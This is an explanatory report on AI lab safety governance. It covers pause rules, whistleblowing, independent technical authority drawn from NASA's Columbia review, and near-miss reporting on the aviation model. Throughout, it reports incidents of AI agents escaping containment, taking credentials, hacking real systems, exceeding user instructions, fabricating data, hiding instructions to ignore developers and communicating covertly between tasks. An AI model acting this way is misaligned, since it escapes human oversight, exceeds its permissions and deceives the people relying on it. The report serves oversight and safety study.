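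| 11:30 p.m. | The engineer can't see the network logs, and the only available control stops the whole run. The engineer posts a question in the team's channel. | The two engineers read the agents' reasoning, file access and network traffic together. They wake the junior colleague who built the tasks, who says that none of them needs the folder. |
| Midnight | Sixty agents have now opened the folder. | The engineers pause the run, cancel the passwords and save the logs. |
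| 1 a.m. | The training score is still climbing, and the engineer turns to a hardware fault. | The engineers find that the behavior began after 8 p.m. and prepare to return to the copy of the model saved then. |
| 3 a.m. | Agents use a password to enter the other project's server. A security analyst sees the alert, assumes that research traffic always looks odd, and closes it. | The run restarts from the 8 p.m. copy without access to the folder. The security engineer watches for other routes to passwords. |
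| 8 a.m. | The research lead sees a good score and suggests discussing the question at the weekly meeting. | The research lead thanks the engineer in front of the team, which files a near-miss report. |
| 11 a.m. | The server's owner discovers the intrusion. Another team has already begun training from the overnight model. | Other teams check whether their own agents can reach password folders. |

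Nobody in the ordinary lab behaves outrageously. The engineer raises the question and the analyst reads the alert, but each sees only a fragment with an innocent explanation. Most of the difference between the labs was in place by 10 p.m., because the shared logs, the control that pauses a run without destroying it, and the list of people to wake had to exist already. The handover matters for the same reason. Kroll and colleagues note that operators at Chernobyl delayed a planned safety test many hours into the night to keep up the plant's power output, and that the late shift didn't recognize the hazardous condition this created.

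The careful lab has lost seven hours of training by pausing, and on many other nights the odd behavior will turn out to be harmless. Pausing is still worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the behavior is dangerous, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the pause. If a pause costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $50 million, pausing is worthwhile at any chance above 0.4%.

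Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely at midnight. The lab also bears all of *c*, while much of *L* may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, so a lab that counted only its own losses would pause too rarely. But an engineer who gets a pointless call four nights a week will eventually stop taking the calls seriously, so the lab would have to keep refining what counts as an alarm.

### Speaking up

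The whole sequence depends on the engineer picking up the phone. The Navy commended the sailor who reported a lost tool, and it also makes such a loss easy to notice. According to *Ike's FOD program stresses importance of FOD walk down*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, mechanics check their toolboxes in the morning, before working on an aircraft, before leaving it and again in the shop. Stray objects ruined five engines on another ship, the *Bataan*, according to the same article.

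Weick tells a similar story about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. After a Redstone missile went out of control during prelaunch testing, von Braun sent champagne to an engineer who had admitted that they might have short-circuited it. The engineer was right, and the admission avoided an expensive redesign. Weick thinks one such story can persuade other people in a company to risk speaking up too. This may matter most for newcomers, who often notice what experienced staff miss but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

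Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of openness. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about severe risks, and employees report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The company also reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who take concerns about severe risks to the authorities. Because these indicators are examples and not a checklist, a company has some room to choose those that make it look good.

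California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower but legally binding. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update whoever used it on the investigation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The engineer with twelve agents and a password folder would struggle to show a danger on that scale, so early warnings depend heavily on how the company treats people who raise them.

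OpenAI's history gave its staff reason to doubt its goodwill. Until May 2024, its exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, left that month and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web.

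In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

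### The firings at OpenAI

These protections did not cover the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Fortune, October 5), Nolan (2026) quotes the legal policy specialist Charlie Bullock, who says that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

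OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR denies that the company fires people for raising concerns and strongly endorses the recommendations in the researchers' letter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't published what any of them disclosed, although Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

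The researchers give a different account. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and that it put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Jasmine Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked.

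OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They may have used that setting to hide something or out of an ordinary habit of privacy, and the deleted messages can't be checked to find out which. Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether it has fired anyone else for raising concerns.

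The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI retaliated. A company has good reasons to guard details of its infrastructure, which could help an attacker. But the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. In what safety specialists call a "just culture", an organization punishes recklessness or concealment but spares people who report honest errors. OpenAI may have been punishing recklessness or concealment, but its staff can't learn what counts as either from dismissals that come without details. An employee with a doubt about a model would now have reason to say less to METR.

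Regulators would also have less information if employees stayed silent. In the complaint, the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. If that is accurate, employees who make reports protected by SB 53 may be among the state's few other sources.

### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues doubt that any company can simply adopt a safety culture. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture grows out of an organization's history and who holds power there. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to take those actions, and culture doesn't reduce risk by a predictable amount. An AI company could copy the Navy's award ceremonies and still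 have engineers who believe that stopping a run will damage their careers.

Kroll and colleagues review past disasters and do not measure AI companies, and they reject speculation about risks from hypothetical future AI. Their point about culture doesn't depend on that rejection, and it is consistent with the fact that evidence for copying any single habit of high-reliability organizations is weak.

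A manager can quickly appoint a devil's advocate, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments that a person assigned to argue the other side improves a group's thinking less than someone who really disagrees. Kroll and colleagues add that the role has little effect when the rest of the group sees it as a procedural exercise. A developer would do better to hire people who sincerely doubt its safety claims, though they would still need access to the data, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

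Managers can give them those things directly, along with much else that Silbey's objection doesn't apply to. They can give the night shift the logs and controls from the example above, and decide in advance which observations are enough to act on. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organization has already agreed to treat it as decisive, because otherwise people reargue the question every time. If the rule were always to pause agents involved in unexplained access to passwords, the engineer wouldn't have to argue for a pause at midnight.

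A developer can also strengthen the standing of its safety staff. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and that team's successor in February 2026, according to The Next Web. A company can keep such teams in place long enough for people to learn whom to call. It can write down what employees may tell each outside evaluator, which might have prevented much of the dispute over METR. It can also require written reasons for dismissing safety staff and have someone outside their chain of command review the decision.

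Kroll and colleagues also cite research showing that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety when they help people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. But a junior engineer's decision to overrule a senior engineer will stand only if management has accepted beforehand that some pauses will cost money and turn out to be unnecessary.

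## Who inside an AI company should be able to stop a training run or a release?

An engineer who pauses a training run needs a working control and a rule that allows the pause. Deciding whether the run may restart is harder, and the person who decides often has a deadline to meet. When NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, people with deadlines to meet were also deciding whether it was safe to proceed. The accident's investigators wanted to take such decisions away from anyone responsible for schedule or cost.

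### The Columbia board's recommendation

In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on many earlier flights and the shuttle program kept approving the next launch. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers chose not to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny before the next flight. NASA headquarters was pressing to complete the core of the space station by February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver counting down to that date.

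The people assessing the foam would miss the deadline if they grounded the shuttle. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told the aviation magazine *Flight International*.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that an independent technical authority take charge of the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. At a minimum, according to the board's list published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would write the standards and be the only body able to grant waivers. It would also analyze trends and hazards, run the hazard reporting systems, decide what counted as an anomaly, and check independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost.

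The waiver power is easy to get around without the power to define anomalies. A program that can't grant itself a waiver can still avoid needing one by deciding that a strange event was normal, much as managers did in October 2002. Control of the money also matters, because a program that pays its own critics can cut their budget.

Companies have the same problem. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the MAX-8 version had key differences that pilots didn't know about. A series of fatal accidents followed.

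The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA, which had one on paper. In early briefings, NASA officials described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. Sailors on the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied did have that power, so a written right to stop work evidently isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of organization.

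### How NASA built its authority and rebuilt it

NASA's first step, described in its 2004 plan for returning to flight, was to found the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which tests and analyzes problems for programs across the agency. The center could give an independent opinion, but it had no authority over the shuttle's requirements.

NASA then placed an independent technical authority in the office of its chief engineer, who delegated power to senior engineers called warrant holders, each covering a particular system or discipline. In a report carried by SpaceRef, the task group overseeing NASA's return to flight concluded that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations. It reasoned that the shuttle program's managers no longer directly controlled technical requirements, which created a check on waiver requests.

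NASA soon replaced that version. In 2006 it moved most of the authority into the engineering organizations at its field centers, closer to the people who worked on the hardware, and set up parallel authorities for safety and crew health. Programs still did not pay the people who exercised technical authority. If a program manager and a technical authority disagreed, each could take the dispute up a separate chain of command, and both chains led to NASA's administrator.

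The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and *Discovery* flew safely in July.

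One safe flight can't show that Griffin was right, as NASA had learned from its long experience with foam. The officials did not have the final say, though the board's phrase "sole waiver-granting authority" might suggest they did. But they could say no without risking their budgets, and everyone could see who had accepted the risk and why.

### Six questions for an AI company

NASA's experience suggests that any body meant to be able to stop an AI developer should control the safety requirements and be able to refuse exceptions. Its funding would come from outside the project it judges, and it would report to someone other than the project's managers. It would also see the evidence firsthand and have the technical competence to understand it.

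Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, places the committee in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

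Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer who, with the chief executive, approves training and release decisions under the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal councils, including one on AGI safety and one on responsibility and safety. Both companies have revised these documents repeatedly, and the entries below follow the 2025 versions.

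| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and board | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the requirements? | Partly. It can propose changes, as can executives. | Partly. It reviews major changes. | Yes. The officer and chief executive propose changes and the board approves them. | Partly. The AGI council reviews how the framework is working. |
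| Can refuse an exception? | No. It recommends. | Yes, for releases. | Probably. The officer decides jointly with the chief executive. | Yes, by withholding approval of a safety plan. |
| Separate funding? | No published budget of its own | Sits in the foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | No published budget of its own | No published budget of its own |
| Separate reporting line? | No | Yes | Partly. The officer is an employee but must report serious breaches to the board. | No. The chief operating officer has co-chaired one council. |
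| Access to evidence? | Direct | Can demand reports from management | Direct for the officer | Direct |
| Technical competence? | High | Mixed. A machine-learning professor has chaired it. | High. A co-founder who was also chief science officer took the post in 2024. | High. A co-founder has led the AGI council. |

Each of these bodies falls short in some way. The Safety Advisory Group probably knows the most about OpenAI's models, but it can only advise. The board committee has the power to say no, but its members have other jobs and depend heavily on management for information. At Anthropic, a chief science officer has an obvious interest in research going ahead, even if that person sincerely cares about safety.

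The bodies also have more to do with releases than with training. OpenAI wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk process applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models used internally. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing and mostly involved a model not meant for release, so even a release committee that worked perfectly might have had no reason to meet.

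### The times OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times between July and September 2026, so we can ask who decided, by what rule, and what the company gave up.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had immediately halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The post uses "we" throughout when describing these decisions and doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

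OpenAI's stated reason was that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models' risks. This is a sensible aim, but outsiders can't check whether a company has met it. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) relayed complaints from social media users that the promised security work was a black box. Some suspected that AI companies might start citing safety when they paused training runs that were going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a body with its own reporting line would make the suspicion easier to dismiss.

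A clearer rule applied on August 7. Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, did so well in tests that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until they were in place, Axios reported. Someone still had to interpret the results, and OpenAI deserves some credit for treating doubt as sufficient reason to act. But because the company had already published the rule, managers who wanted to continue would have had to break it or argue that it didn't apply.

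The stop on September 20 went worse. While looking for the answer to a question, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

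If this alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule, staff overran the limit by about two hours. Under the rule, the safety, security and research teams are called in and "those teams" are expected to pause, but it doesn't specify who acts if they disagree. It also gives researchers a say in whether to stop their own run.

Several days later OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running, according to Beijing Business Today. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and it announced on October 23 that it had resumed. During the pause, it moved training into environments without internet access and used its strongest models to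 attack them. The attacks found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI itself set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met it.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized limits and one of accurately reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

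This is the best example of a company turning down a nearly finished product, and a safety official explained it publicly. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership had the final say, so Jain may have recommended the decision, made it with delegated power, or only announced it. The criterion was a comparison with the previous model rather than a published threshold. In May, OpenAI described most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. The comparison is easy to apply, but a series of models could each pass it even if the starting point was already poor.

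### What stopping cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and said the security work had seriously delayed its research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon but said the first pause would affect later releases, according to Yicai. The company was also under financial pressure. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and some investors were disappointed with its revenue.

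Shelving the release seems to have hurt OpenAI less. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. OpenAI's flagship was delayed by perhaps six weeks. Lost sales don't appear in any public account, so the harm may be greater than it seems.

OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the site ai-today.org. Anthropic has also held back at times. It withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of the model's hacking ability, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused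 non-essential training after its own agents escaped test environments.

The tools for stopping AI workloads have improved since September. On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which tracks and stops them, according to its *Safety* news page. The company can now halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, and monitoring stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but it depends on the switch working this time and on somebody giving the instruction.

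### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

A technical authority can refuse permission, but somebody also has to check whether its refusals have any effect. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model for dividing up risk management that comes from banking and other industries. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build models and manage the risks of their own work. The second is specialists in risk, safety and compliance who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which examines both and reports to the board.

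In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors in this model stay out of operating decisions because they could not fairly review a pause they had ordered. The technical authority would belong in the second line, with a stronger veto than most risk departments have.

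An auditor might have caught OpenAI's failed shutdown. The engineers who built the shutdown mechanism had reason to believe it worked, but an auditor would have asked to see it stop a real run and told the board if it hadn't. Auditors could also sample old alerts to find out whether staff had followed the 30-minute rule when nobody senior was watching.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people able to recognize bad practice. Finding those people may be the hardest problem, because few understand both auditing and the training of frontier models, and most who do could earn more building the models. Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated senior roles for safety staff but warn of symbolic compliance, in which an organization carries out risk-management activities for their own sake. An audit team would be doing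 this if it only checked that every training run had a completed form.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed shelving Astra, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes to work up to safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, but calls this an aspiration for now. If a run could not continue without a safety case, researchers would have to show that it was safe enough, and nobody would have to prove it dangerous to stop it. The value of this requirement would depend on who could reject the safety case.

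### The White House commitments

The US government has now asked for something similar. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29.

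Most of these companies already have safety staff, so the promise will change little unless those staff gain new powers. Oddly, minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies must have hired auditors. An auditor could spend that month learning how a company works, but the company could also use the gap to choose an auditor whose methods it likes.

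The companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, so the auditors would lack separate funding. Financial auditors have long worked this way, with some success and some notorious failures, and they have had settled standards and legal liability to strengthen their position. The White House commitments have no legal force, though some states are adding their own audit requirements.

### Does independence cost expertise and speed?

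An independent reviewer will usually know less about a model than the team training it. NASA's second design suggests a partial solution. It kept the authority among working engineers but separated their pay and reporting line from the program. An AI developer could have safety engineers sit with a research team and read its transcripts every day, while a board committee set their budget and decided their promotions. The safety engineers might still adopt the team's outlook, so the company would probably have to rotate them.

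No one inside a company can be completely financially independent of it. NASA headquarters could fund its technical authority with public money that did not depend on when the shuttle flew. At an AI developer, nearly all the money comes from customers and investors who want new models, and safety staff often hold shares. Giving those staff cash bonuses that don't depend on releases would help a little.

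A body with no schedule duty may also be too cautious, because it bears little of the cost of delay. The earlier rule for pausing, *p* × *L* > *c*, can show how large the effect might be. Suppose a decision-maker feels a share *k* of the cost of a pause and a share *s* of the loss from an accident. That person will pause only when

*p* > *kc* / *sL*

In the earlier example of a $200,000 pause and a $50 million breach, the threshold for pausing was a 0.4% chance of a breach. A research director who feels the full cost of the delay but only a tenth of the loss will wait until that chance reaches 4%, while a safety official who feels a tenth of the cost and all of the loss will pause at 0.04%.

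The official's worst mistake is an unnecessary pause, which wastes about $180,000 on average, while the director's is letting a run continue at an expected net cost of about $1.8 million. For a single decision, that favors the official. But small risks come up much more often than large ones, so the official's mistakes could add up to more. Unnecessary pauses are also more expensive when they halt all frontier training for weeks, which costs far more than $200,000.

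Separating the power to stop a run from the power to restart it would remove much of the concern about speed. An on-call engineer should be able to stop a run at once, without waiting for an independent authority. That authority could decide on restarts, which are rarely urgent to the minute, with a time limit on its review so that it can't block a run by doing nothing. The chief executive might keep the power to overrule it, as Griffin did, but would have to do so in writing, attach the authority's objection, and send a copy to the board.

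OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. If an authority had been responsible for the restart, it would have had no deadline to meet and a good reason to ask what other teams had seen. It might then have learned of the agents' message board before the tests resumed.

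## How would near-miss reporting work for AI?

An independent authority at OpenAI could have learned of the agents' message board only if the people who had seen it reported it. Aviation has had a system for collecting such reports since 1976, and it relies on people being willing to admit their own mistakes.

### How aviation's system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

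The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, tried to collect near-miss reports itself in 1975. Few pilots wanted to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since, with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants can report anything that seemed unsafe, including something they did themselves. The system depends on individuals because the person who made an error is often the only one who knows about it. The reports go to NASA, which can't fine anyone or take away a license.

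At least two analysts read each report and look for urgent hazards. Many of the program's analysts are former pilots or controllers. They may phone the reporter to ask about things a form doesn't capture, such as why the wrong altitude seemed right, so reporters have to give their names at first. NASA then removes names and other identifying details from the report and sends back the part of the form that identified the reporter, stamped with the date. It keeps no copy of that part, so neither an employer nor the FAA can obtain one later.

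The stamped slip is the pilot's proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a basic lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included. The waiver lets pilots report mistakes for other people's benefit with less risk to themselves, and its exceptions keep reckless pilots from using a report to escape punishment.

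When analysts find a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, but it can't order a repair. It also publishes the anonymized reports in a searchable database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter, so people who file can see that somebody read what they wrote.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file and those who need the waiver have an extra reason to file. They are more useful for finding hazards that nobody was looking for.

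### What counts as a near miss

An AI reporting system would need a definition of a near miss that an engineer can apply even when tired. In October, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA proposed one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

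In aviation, a near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm. The agencies count an event as a near miss as soon as an agent gets past its limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Some of the events of 2026 are near misses under one definition but not the other.

They agree about the four cases in which Claude models entered real systems. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack fictional targets in hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. The agencies' definition covers implicit limits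 as well as explicit ones, and it specifically mentions agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error. This counters a possible argument that the attacks were instructed because the models had orders to hack something and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. Any other run among these transcripts that had a live connection was a near miss, because only the model's choices kept the mistake from affecting somebody's server.

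The definitions classify the visa form submissions differently. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. Under a definition based on harm, this is at most a near miss, and only if someone can explain what serious harm could have resulted. Under the agencies' definition, it looks like a control incident. The agencies' definition seems more useful, since a Claude model that submitted a different form sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

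The third case involves Trajectory Labs, a company taking part in an outside evaluation of how AI agents behave. In three events in October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents didn't access any private data. These events were near misses if judged by harm, but probably incidents if judged by control, because attacking a stranger's website breaks an obvious limit even if the attack fails. It is also unclear who should have reported them. The evaluator, the model's developer and the website's owner may each know a different part of what happened, so a rule that applied only to developers could miss these events.

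The agencies' criterion is easier for the engineer on duty to apply, because the engineer usually knows what the agent had permission to do but may have no idea what might have happened next. Harm is a better basis for deciding how quickly to tell outsiders and whether a company deserves protection from penalties.

### What the companies report now

On September 5, the day after outside researchers published their findings about the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE. The rules came out on September 16.

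*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. The safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI expects to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

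This is quick by any industry's standards, and OpenAI adopted it voluntarily. But employees submit their reports to their employer, which also decides what the public hears. About two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Whatever the reason, someone at an outside body such as NASA would now seem safer to talk to than a manager.

OpenAI released six cases with the new rules:

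- An unreleased model in the Astra family left itself instructions to ignore developer messages. It hid them in the summaries that it writes to keep track of long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code on GitHub for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the earnings data a user wanted, it made the data up.
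- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training exercises swapped requests and answers through OpenAI's internal software repository.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions limited them to local files.

None of these seems to have done serious harm, so they are closer to what ASRS collects than the Hugging Face breach is. The fifth is the most instructive, because agents passing notes through a software repository had looked like a curiosity until July, when some of them used the same method while preparing an attack.

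OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date one of the uploads to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least five months to notice that upload.

Anthropic has published accounts of its own incidents on July 30, September 9 and October 9. The last, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), covers less serious incidents. Claude had submitted real forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also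 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, some tests of a web-browsing agent must be less realistic.

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models were misreading evidence in ways that let them carry on, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The July report was still worth publishing, even though its explanation needed correcting. A company that has only days to report will often know what happened well before it knows why, so a good form would have separate sections for the events and their causes, and treat the causes as provisional.

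### Too many reports to read

Near-miss reporting in aviation relies on persuading people to report events that left no other trace, whereas AI developers can record nearly everything an agent does and then have to find the few runs that matter.

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. At ten minutes each, people would have needed more than 750 working years to read those, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

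Seven serious runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs would still produce about 48,000 false alarms, or almost 7,000 for every serious run. Reading them at ten minutes each would take four people a year, which is just about manageable. If the filter flagged ten times as many harmless runs, the work would take 40 people, who would have strong reason to start skimming.

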